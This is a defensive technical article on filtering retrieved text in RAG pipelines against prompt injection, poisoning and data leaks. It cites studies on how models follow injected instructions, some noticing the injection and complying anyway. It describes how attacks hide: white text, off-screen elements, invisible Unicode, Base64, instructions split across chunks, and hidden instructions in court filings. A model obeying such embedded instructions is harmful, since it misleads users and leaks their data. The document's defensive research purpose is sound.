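# Input validation for retrieval-augmented generation: detecting and removing malicious instructions and sensitive text

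## How a retrieved document can redirect a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question and adds passages from them to the language model's prompt, the text the model works from. This lets the model use information that its training data lacks, such as recent events or a company's private records. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the technique in 2020, and companies now use it for tasks such as customer support and internal search.

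The same arrangement creates a security problem, because anyone who can add text to the document collection may be able to put text into the prompt, and language models tend to follow instructions in their prompts. Exploiting this tendency is called prompt injection. One defence is input validation, in which an input filter checks text before the model receives it and rejects, withholds or cleans any text that fails. The part of the filter that scores or labels each text is called the detector. Programmers have validated input for decades, but prose is much harder to validate than a date or a postcode.

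### One question, four chunks

Imagine a company that sells home routers and runs an assistant for its customers. The assistant answers from help pages, which employees write, and old support tickets, which customers write. A customer asks how to get a refund for a faulty router.

Most of the processing happens before a user asks a question. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software splits each document into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as units. Chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk buries its main point and a short one can separate a sentence from the context that gives it meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system stores these vectors in an index.

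When the question comes in, the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness between a question vector q and a chunk vector c is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The retriever keeps the best matches, and a second model, the reranker, often compares them with the question more carefully and reorders them. The application then joins the top few chunks to the question, normally below the developer's standing instructions, and sends everything to the generator, the language model that writes the answer.

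Suppose the application keeps four chunks, three from the refunds help page and one from a ticket in which a customer complained last spring about a slow refund. The ticket matches the question well, but it also contains a sentence telling the assistant to send anyone who asks about refunds to a web address outside the company. Similarity scores measure topic, not who wrote a chunk or what the writer was entitled to ask for, so the application puts that sentence in the prompt near the company's real policy. The customer with the faulty router did nothing wrong and never sees the ticket.

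### Why the generator may obey the ticket

A generator receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the help page, the ticket and the question, and the generator writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label text as coming from, say, the user or an outside tool, and model makers train their models to give some roles more authority than others. This training lets the tags influence the model's output, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions with more authority.

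Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise the tag from that activity. Since the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then wrapped a short conversation about gardening, including the model's own earlier reasoning, in user tags. The probes still classified the reasoning as the model's reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%, so its style had outweighed the tag. That case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pattern held in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion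 to 70% where they measured the most.

A language model may give a sentence in a ticket some of the weight of a legitimate request if it sounds like one, even under a heading that marks it as retrieved material, though this will not always happen. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test in which two current assistants, Claude and Codex, received an algebra quiz with five required problems on the printed page. One version of the file also held invisible text, including a sixth problem, a request for the model's identity and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Both assistants solved the sixth problem, despite noting that it was missing from the printed page, but did not act on the other two requests. The test had only one run per assistant and version, so it cannot give a failure rate. It does suggest that injected requests are more worrying when they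 look like part of the assistant's job, as a line about where to send refund queries would to a support assistant.

A retrieved document can redirect a model even when nobody intends harm. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless leftovers in the model's input, such as to-do notes and formatting hints. If a retrieved help page still contains an editor's reminder to cut it to two sentences, the model could, in principle, give a two-sentence answer.

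### Dates, database queries and free text

A date field is easy to validate because dates have a fixed format. A program can require the form YYYY-MM-DD, check that the month and day exist, and reject everything else, so nothing that passes can be a command.

Surnames are harder to validate because the program has to accept O'Brien, and the apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL, the language in which programs query databases. If a program builds its query by inserting the surname directly into a line of SQL, a visitor can type characters that end the surname and start a new command, an attack called SQL injection. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as data whatever characters it contains, so the program does not need to recognise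 suspicious surnames.

The programmer Simon Willison drew this parallel when he proposed the name "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he hoped for a model interface with one slot for instructions and others for data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post, calling this solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

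The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection at all. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that the comparison leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database processes commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that separation, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce. Training the model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking which passages are data, tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", the older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. On this view, developers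 should assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the system can do when that happens.

This argument is strong against relying on a filter alone but weaker against having one at all. David C accepts that some techniques lower the odds of a successful attack, and warns most strongly against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request indefinitely. Support documents are especially hard to filter because they consist largely of instructions, such as a help page's direction to hold down the reset button for ten seconds or a customer's request in a ticket for a call back after six. Grammar alone can't distinguish those sentences from the one about the outside web address. The detector has to determine whom a sentence addresses and what would happen if the generator acted on it.

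### Four threats, and what a filter can see of them

In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction intended to override what the application's builder wanted. The security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested short handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts for GPT-3, then a leading model. The better attacks made the strongest version of GPT-3 print a string of the attacker's choosing 58.6% of the time and reveal the developer's instructions 23.6% of the time. An input filter can check the entire attack because it is all in the user's message, though the detector may still fail to recognise it.

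In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts an instruction in a document that the system later retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on purpose-built test applications. For some of the Bing tests, the researchers hid instructions in the code of a web page and opened the page beside the chat window, where the model could read it. Instructions that the chat interface normally blocked got through this way. A filter that checks only the user's question misses indirect injection, however good its detector is, so it has to check the retrieved chunks as well.

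The firm General Analysis has already demonstrated an attack through support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, described how a developer's coding assistant read customer messages while it had privileged access to the company's database. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the planted text instructed the system to copy private data into a field that the attacker could read. The router company's assistant can only write answers, so an attack on it could do less damage, but it could still mislead a customer or repeat private information from another chunk. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that criminals have also hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing messages.

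In knowledge poisoning, someone plants a false statement rather than an instruction, for example that the company refunds faulty routers only within three days of purchase, and the generator repeats it. According to Mu and colleagues, this works only if the planted text resembles the target question closely enough for the retriever to select it and is persuasive enough to override what the model would otherwise have answered. The statement contains no instruction for a detector to find and has the same form as a true one, so checking it requires knowledge of the facts or of where the document came from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 studies and concluded that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent poisoning. They also found that 42 of 64 papers mainly about attacks dealt with planting content before retrieval,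 while only 4 of 56 defence papers dealt mainly with protecting the collection at that stage.

Sensitive text can be exposed without an attacker. Tickets contain names, addresses and account numbers, and the retriever may fetch one customer's ticket to answer another customer's question. An input filter can recognise many such details by their format and replace them with placeholders, which is called redaction. But it cannot tell from the text whether the user has a right to see them. An account number can safely be shown to its owner but not to a stranger, so the system also needs access controls that check the user's identity.

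### Recall, false positives and attack success

Three measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of malicious texts that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks after which the generator does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the router company tests a detector on 1,000 chunks, 100 of which contain an injected instruction (the counts are invented):

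| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chunks with an injected instruction | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless chunks | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is 18/900, or 2%. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in this test set, so false alarms make up a larger share of flags there.

The attack success rate can't be calculated from the table alone, because it also depends on the generator. If the filter withholds every flagged chunk, ten of the 100 attacks reach the generator. The attack success rate is then 6% if the generator follows six of them, zero if it follows none, and 10% if it follows all ten, with the same recall in each case. A detector with excellent recall can still be of little use if the attacks it misses are the effective ones.

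The system described in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. It screened the user's question, restricted the authority of retrieved text and checked the finished answer, so input filtering alone does not account for the improvement. The best single-layer defence in the comparison left attack success at 38.6%.

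An attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted for judging, because participants could try an attack privately and submit it only if it looked promising. The rate depends on the judging method too. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while mechanical checks counted 15.4%.

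Low success rates can also mislead because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts (about one in 200) against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% (about one in 12) against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for its predecessor.

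## Choosing what to check, where, and what to do with flagged text

An input filter can check text at four points: when a user asks a question, when a document enters the index, when the retriever returns chunks, and when the application has assembled the full prompt. The same detector could run at all four, but the text to check and the time available would differ at each.

### The user's question

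Checking the question costs little because questions are short and the filter can run before the application pays for retrieval or generation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. When it blocks a question, the developer pays for the check but not for the language model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

This check can catch only direct injection. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small detector on pairs of questions and retrieved passages, with every attack in the passage. When Rai hid the passages, the detector caught none of the attacks.

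### Documents entering the index

A filter that checks documents as they enter the index can use a slow detector and leave doubtful cases for a person, because no user is waiting for an answer. It can also read the original file instead of the text extracted from it. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) tested a small detector on web pages with injected instructions. It scored an attack passage above a harmless one about 94% of the time when it read the page's HTML, and 87% when it read plain text. The HTML covered more of the page, which may explain part of the gap.

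A check at this point misses anything that never enters the index, such as a web page the application fetches live. It also has to work without the user's question, though that may matter little. When Rai hid the questions in a test on synthetic data that resembled the training data, recall fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

Suppose the router company has a million chunks and a detector that takes 37 milliseconds (ms) per chunk, the speed that Rai measured. One scan of the index takes

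1,000,000 × 0.037 s = 37,000 s ≈ 10.3 hours.

Scanning the whole index once is manageable, but the company has to scan it again whenever it improves the detector. The new version might flag a ticket that the old one passed two years ago, and the company can only find out by running it on that ticket. Ahmed and colleagues propose retraining their question classifier every month. On that schedule, scanning the index would take about 123 hours of computing a year. Storing each chunk's score and the detector version saves some of this work. The company can then change the threshold without rescanning, and after an upgrade it can start with the chunks that the retriever fetches most often.

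Chunking can also hide a malicious instruction by splitting it. For example, one sentence in a ticket might describe an outside web address as the new refunds page, and the next might tell the assistant to send customers there. If a chunk boundary falls between them, a detector that checks one chunk at a time receives a false but harmless-looking statement and then an instruction without the address, and it may pass both. If the retriever later fetches both chunks, the generator receives the whole instruction.

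Overlapping chunks reduce this risk. Ghadamyari and Habibi used chunks of 512 words that each shared 128 words with the next, so any passage of up to 128 words appears whole in at least one chunk. This overlap produces a third more chunks, which would lengthen the router company's scan to 13.7 hours. Scanning each document before splitting it also works, if the detector accepts text that long.

### Chunks after retrieval

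A filter that runs after retrieval reads only the text about to enter the prompt, including live web pages, and always uses the current detector. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes such filters as the dominant published defence against RAG poisoning.

This check makes users wait longer for an answer. The detector took 293 to 404 ms to check a single chunk, depending on the software, so checking ten chunks one after another would add about three to four seconds to every question. Sending the ten chunks as one batch would shorten the wait, since a full batch of 32 took only about 1.2 seconds. Rai's 37 ms is the average time per chunk in batches of 32, so the estimate for the index scan still holds, because a scan can use full batches.

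The detector that Ghadamyari and Habibi favoured took 76 ms per passage, or 0.76 seconds for ten checked in sequence. A much larger language model separated attacks from harmless passages better, but it took 1.15 seconds per passage and cost about ten times as much.

If the detector scores chunks without using the question, the company can store the scores and avoid most repeat checks. The filter then runs the detector on a retrieved chunk only if the chunk has no score from the detector's current version. Without stored scores, 100,000 questions with ten chunks each would require a million checks, as many as scanning the whole index.

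It also matters whether the filter runs before or after the retriever makes its final selection. Ghadamyari and Habibi filled two thirds of a pool of candidate pages with machine-written clickbait. With no filter, the generator answered 28% of questions correctly. Removing fake pages from the final ten did not help (23%), because on average less than one page per question was left. When the filter checked 30 candidates before the final selection, genuine pages could replace the fake ones, and accuracy rose to 83%. This required three checks for every page that reached the generator. The clickbait contained no injected instructions, but any filter that only removes text can leave the generator with too little material in the same way.

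### The assembled prompt

A check on the finished prompt covers all of its text, including an instruction that an attacker has split between two documents. But the prompt also contains the developer's own instructions, which can look like an attack. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* illustrates this with a developer's line telling the model that it is a banking assistant and a user's line telling it that it is a chemistry expert. Developers should therefore leave their own instructions out of the text that the detector reads.

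Even then, a single score for the whole prompt does not identify the chunk responsible, so the application has to reject the request or check the chunks separately. Checking the assembled prompt therefore works better as a second check than as the only one.

### Which text commercial filters read

When Amazon Bedrock Guardrails runs with Knowledge Bases, Bedrock's own document search, it checks the user's input and the generated answer but not the retrieved passages, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. The malicious ticket would go straight to the generator, and only the check on the answer could stop the result.

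When developers assemble their own prompts and call a model through Bedrock's InvokeModel interface, the prompt attack filter does nothing unless they put tags around the user's input. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that checking the question alone may be enough when search results come from trusted sources. The router company's help pages might count as trusted sources, but its tickets don't.

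AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes ApplyGuardrail, an interface that checks text without calling a language model. The company could send the tickets to it, but AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts, so the company would first need to test how well the filter recognises an instruction inside a ticket.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter has a separate check for documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, this check looks for instructions in third-party material such as emails and web pages, and the developer chooses whether it runs on the user's input, the responses of outside tools, or both. If tickets arrive as a tool's response and the developer has selected only user input, the filter will not check them.

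### What each layer added in one study

In the framework that Ahmed and colleagues published in June 2026, the first layer checks the user's question against a list of known attack phrases and scores it with a small classifier. The second layer labels each part of the prompt by source, indicates to the generator which sources have authority, and searches the retrieved chunks for a shorter list of phrases. It removes or labels any chunk that matches. The third layer checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the assistant's usual manner.

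The researchers tested the framework on a customer-support assistant with 500 documents, using GPT-4o and two small open models. The test set contained 184 direct attacks, 100 attacks in documents and 224 harmless questions.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 71.4% |
| Question check | 44.2% |
| Source labels and chunk scan | 51.8% |
| Answer check | 38.6% |
| Question check, source labels and chunk scan | 31.5% |
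| Question check and answer check | 26.7% |
| Source labels, chunk scan and answer check | 22.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% |

With only the two layers that act before generation (the question check, and the source labels with the chunk scan), 31.5% of attacks still succeed. Adding the answer check lowers the success rate by 20.2 percentage points. Adding the source labels and chunk scan to the other two layers lowers it by 15.4 points, and adding the question check to the other two lowers it by 11.1.

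Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones, which is wrong: the separate reductions add up to 79.6 points, and the combined reduction is 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of attacks whatever the others have done. The expected success rate is then

71.4% × (44.2/71.4) × (51.8/71.4) × (38.6/71.4) ≈ 17.3%.

The measured 11.3% is better than that, so the layers probably catch different attacks. This makes sense because the question check can stop only direct attacks.

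Other results deserve less confidence. The 4.8% false positive rate comes from harmless questions, so it doesn't measure how often the chunk scan removes a good help page. It is also lower than the 5.1% for the question check alone, which is odd because the other layers can't unblock a question that the first layer blocks. The paper reports a total of 2,840 attacks in the full dataset, but the sources add up to 2,240. Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, eight used mild suggestions in documents that matched no phrase on the list.

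### Choosing an action

Once the detector flags something, the filter has to act on it. If it flags the ticket that the retriever fetched for the refund question, the company has these options:

| Action | What the customer receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | A refusal | One planted ticket blocks every question that retrieves it |
| Quarantine the document | An answer from the three help-page chunks | A false alarm removes useful text |
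| Strip the passage | An answer from the help page and the rest of the ticket | Part of the instruction may remain |
| Redact the span | An answer without the sensitive name or number | Any injected instruction remains |
| Pass it on with a warning label | An answer from all four chunks | The generator may obey the ticket anyway |

Rejection suits direct injection because the refusal goes to the person who wrote the text. When the problem is in a document, rejection penalises a customer who did nothing wrong, so quarantine is usually the better default. Quarantine can also be reversed, which is important for a collection full of instructions. The defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals, and most of the wrongly flagged text contained instruction-like language, as technical documentation does.

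Stripping out a malicious instruction preserves more of the document, but the filter has to find where the instruction begins and ends. Redaction is for sensitive details, such as account numbers, which usually have clearer boundaries.

The evidence that warnings help is weak. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests, telling the generator not to follow instructions in the retrieved text lowered the attack success rate only from 30.9% to 27.9%. Cleaning the text lowered it to 13.1%. Also asking for a citation after every sentence did not lower it further (13.6%), but then dropping the passages the detector flagged cut it to 5.7%.

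Microsoft offers a stronger form of labelling called spotlighting. It converts documents to base-64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, so that the model treats the documents as less trustworthy. The encoded text is longer, which can raise costs, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer.

Filters can also combine actions, like those Kumar and Sahaym describe, which pass, escalate or block each document. The router company could pass documents with low scores, quarantine those with high scores and send the rest to an employee, at least when documents enter the index and there is time for a review. Before it blocks anything, it could run the filter in a mode that only records detections to see what would have been removed. AWS and Microsoft both provide such a mode.

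### When the detector is unavailable

A detector can crash, time out or return an unreadable result. Ghadamyari and Habibi's system passes any passage that has no score, a policy known as failing open. This keeps the assistant working but leaves those passages unchecked, so an attacker who can overload the detector can bypass it. Failing closed, which withholds unchecked passages, is safer but can leave the assistant with no passages to answer from.

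The company can use different policies at different points. Failing closed does little harm when documents enter the index, because new ones can wait in a queue until the detector is working again. After retrieval, the filter could withhold unchecked tickets and still use help pages that passed an earlier scan. The customer with the faulty router would then get a normal answer from the three help-page chunks. If no checked text remains, the assistant can ask the customer to try again later. The case for failing closed would be stronger if the assistant could issue refunds itself.

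Some detectors check only the beginning of a long text. Ghadamyari and Habibi, for example, cut each text at 8,000 characters before passing it to the detector. A filter with a limit like this should check the remainder separately or withhold it, since a low score for the beginning doesn't show that the rest is safe. The company should also count the chunks that enter prompts without a score. Without that count, the log looks the same whether the detector found no attacks or broke and let text through unchecked.

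### Attackers who want a document withheld

Kumar and Sahaym write that one possible goal of an attacker is to get legitimate documents blocked. Suppose the router company lets customers comment below its help pages, and someone posts a comment on the refunds page that looks like an attack. If the filter quarantines the whole page, the assistant can no longer retrieve the real refund policy. The best remaining match might then be a planted ticket with a false three-day limit.

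Related attacks have worked in experiments. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that, in the best case for an attacker with full access to a safety filter, inserting about 30 characters of text could make the filter reject harmless requests more than 97% of the time. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted text in document collections that made language models refuse legitimate questions. Those refusals came from the generator, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about input filters that quarantine documents.

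The company can limit the damage by storing each customer comment as a separate document, so that flagging a comment does not remove the help page it was posted on. It can also keep the last approved version of every help page and use that version while an employee reviews a flagged one. The filter should send an alert whenever it withholds a page that employees wrote or that the retriever fetches often, because customers are unlikely to notice it is missing.

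## Extracting and normalising text before it is checked

Most detectors take plain text as input, so software must first extract it from the web page, PDF or Word file. The extracted text often differs from what a person sees on opening the file, because it can include hidden words or omit visible ones. If the filter then cleans the detector's copy but not the generator's, the person, the detector and the generator each get a different version of the document, and an attacker can put an instruction in a version that nobody checks.

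### A court filing with white text

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed papers in a Connecticut court that contained extra text in white, 3-point type. Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the text was an instruction for any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. Bush and Gray (2026) wrote in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the case on paper.

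Elliott called the text an audit of the court's AI systems. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling, but on August 6 Spader punished the attempt. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order at length. Elliott had kept hiding messages after the court warned against it, once on the morning of the hearing, and Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Requiring paper filings also removes any white text, which leaves no mark on a printed page.

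A Brazilian court's AI flagged hidden text in a similar attempt, and the lawyers responsible were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Spader's order rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Office files often break that premise without anyone intending it. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) analysed ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places in these formats where at least one program picks up text that a reader can't see, and 12 where at least one omits text that a reader can see.

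An extractor can also preserve a document's content but change its meaning. In one of Li's spreadsheets, a cell holds 1,000,000, but its number format displays the value in thousands, so a person sees $1,000 while a popular extractor returns 1,000,000. Files of this kind misled all four chat assistants tested, and three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials. As with knowledge poisoning, these files contain no injected instructions for a detector to find.

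### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often web pages carry instructions for AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added matches from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 total matches as real instructions, on 11,722 pages. The others were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

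About 70% of the confirmed instructions were in places that a browser never displays, but many of these would not normally reach a RAG system. HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, contained 7,887 of the instructions, and indexing software normally discards them. Of the other 7,500 confirmed instructions, 2,892 were in comments, metadata or machine-readable descriptions for search engines, and 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reopened those pages in January 2026, they could still find 2,939 of the 4,608, and the pages' styling hid 92% of these from readers.

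Only 13 of the instructions were meant to obtain secrets. The largest group was meant to produce nonsense output, such as random numbers, and thousands of others were meant to detect AI crawlers or stop them from reusing content. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, and visitors leaving comments or posts wrote 1.8%. The router company's tickets come from its customers, so the visitors' instructions are the closest match to its problem.

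To see whether models would comply, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms:

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---:|
| Plain text, with the markup stripped out | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% |

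Small models had the highest compliance rate, at 8% on plain text. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the loss of HTML markup, which shows the model that a passage comes from a comment or a hidden element. Part of the gap arose because about 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only to 1.4% and the raw rate to 0.3%, so plain text still has the highest rate. Most RAG systems store text in this form.

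These rates apply to mostly static, generic instructions and a single task. An attacker who tailored the instructions to one particular assistant might do better. In six runs, the model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

### Cleaning a file, in order

A cleaning routine has to parse the file, compare the extracted text with what a reader sees, handle any differences, normalise the characters, decode any encoded passages and pass the result to the detector. The order matters because some steps destroy evidence that others need. For example, converting a page to plain text removes the colour information needed to identify white text.

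The filter should use the same extraction software as the index. If the filter's parser skips footnotes but the index's parser includes them, an instruction in a footnote reaches the generator unchecked. The parser should also record where each piece of text came from and how it was formatted. Attackers can use ready-made tools to exploit gaps in parsing. Xu and colleagues list one, PhantomText, which hides text for a system to pick up as it loads documents.

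**Comparing.** For a web page, the filter can open the page in an automated browser and test whether each element is visible. Khodayari and colleagues looked for elements that the page's style rules switch off, shrink to a pixel, push off the screen or cover with something else. They also measured contrast, using the standard formula

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21 and white on white scores 1. The study treated anything below 4.5 as hidden, which is the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. That is generous, since a common mid-grey (#777777) on white scores 4.48 and most people can read it. A filter that deletes text needs a limit much closer to 1.

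For a PDF, the filter can make an image of each page, run character recognition on it and compare the words with the extracted text. It needs both versions because character recognition alone may miss text hidden inside the file, while extraction alone may miss words that exist only as pixels (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026). That paper, *CrackedPDFs*, also tested how much layout evidence helps, using 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. A detector that combined the text with features such as white type and off-page coordinates correctly classified 95.9% of a set in which every attack was paired with a similar harmless PDF. Detectors that used only the file's structure did poorly on such pairs. The PDFs were all one page long and came from one generator, and the researchers make no claim about real-world files. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that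 found the hidden prompt in all 26 of its test documents, an encouraging result from a very small test.

Rendering every file is slow, so Li proposes Prism, a program that uses an Office file's markup to work out what Word or Excel would display. It takes about 0.5 ms per document, so 100,000 files would take less than a minute. It sends only unclear cases to be rendered.

**Dropping or labelling.** The obvious policy is to delete whatever a reader can't see, but much hidden text is there for a good reason:

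| Hidden text | Ordinary use | What deleting it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Notes between developers | Very little |
| Elements hidden by a style rule | Menus, and answers that open on a click | Most of a questions-and-answers page |
| Alternative text and ARIA labels | Descriptions for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users | The only description in words of a diagram |
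| Metadata | Titles, dates, link previews | Titles that help the retriever |
| Invisible text in a PDF | The searchable layer behind a scanned page | The whole text of a scanned manual |

The last row shows why the comparison has to come first. Scanning software often lays invisible text over the picture of a page to make it searchable. The filter can keep invisible words that character recognition also finds in the picture, but it should remove any sentence that appears only in the invisible layer.

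The router company could delete comments and white text, and keep alternative text, labelled as such. A picture of the router's back panel may be useless to a language model without the description of where the reset button is. The label mainly helps the detector and any employee who reviews the chunk. Logging what the filter removes also makes sense, because white text in a support ticket is suspicious whatever it says, and an employee may want to see the rest of that customer's tickets.

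**Normalising.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters that take up no space and many characters that look alike. An invisible character inside a word doesn't change how the word looks, but an exact search for the word will miss it. Whether invisible characters survive extraction depends on the file. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test in which 130 were put into a PDF, and 20 were recovered with one font and two with another. The filter therefore has to check the extracted text for these characters rather than infer from the file type whether they are present.

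The usual treatment is to apply NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces variants of a character with a plain form (a full-width A becomes an ordinary A), and then remove invisible characters. Both steps can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, which would make a technical specification wrong, and it can change the meaning of a code sample. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so removing them all introduces spelling mistakes.

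NFKC also does not undo another common disguise, swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. The Cyrillic а looks the same as the Latin a, but NFKC keeps them distinct because they are different letters. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would garble Russian text, so a safer rule converts look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

**Decoding.** Web addresses, emails and data files often contain encoded text, for example in Base64, and a capable model can often decode it unaided. The filter should decode what it can and give the detector both the decoded copy and the original. It shouldn't overwrite the original, because a help page may need to show the encoded form, and a serial number that resembles Base64 would decode to gibberish. Decoded text can contain invisible characters, so it needs normalising too. Limiting the number of decoding rounds stops someone from overloading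 the filter with many layers of encoding.

**Using the same text for detection and generation.** Apart from those extra decoded copies, the detector should check exactly the text that the generator will receive. If the detector checks the original and the generator receives the cleaned version, an instruction broken up by invisible characters may get past the detector, and the cleaning step will then put it back together. If the detector checks the cleaned version and the generator receives the original, the generator receives characters that were never checked. The simplest solution is to store the cleaned text once and build both the detector's input and the prompt from it. The stored text should include titles, file names and picture descriptions if the application adds them to the prompt. Documents need to be rescanned when the extraction software changes, just as they do when the detector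 changes.

### How much cleaning helped in one benchmark

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested some of these steps on a complete RAG system. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in five kinds of carrier, and measured how often the generator followed those instructions. One defence sanitised the HTML by removing hidden elements and risky attributes. Another normalised the text by applying NFKC and stripping invisible characters. A third required the generator to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence, and regenerated any sentence without one.

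| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All three defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

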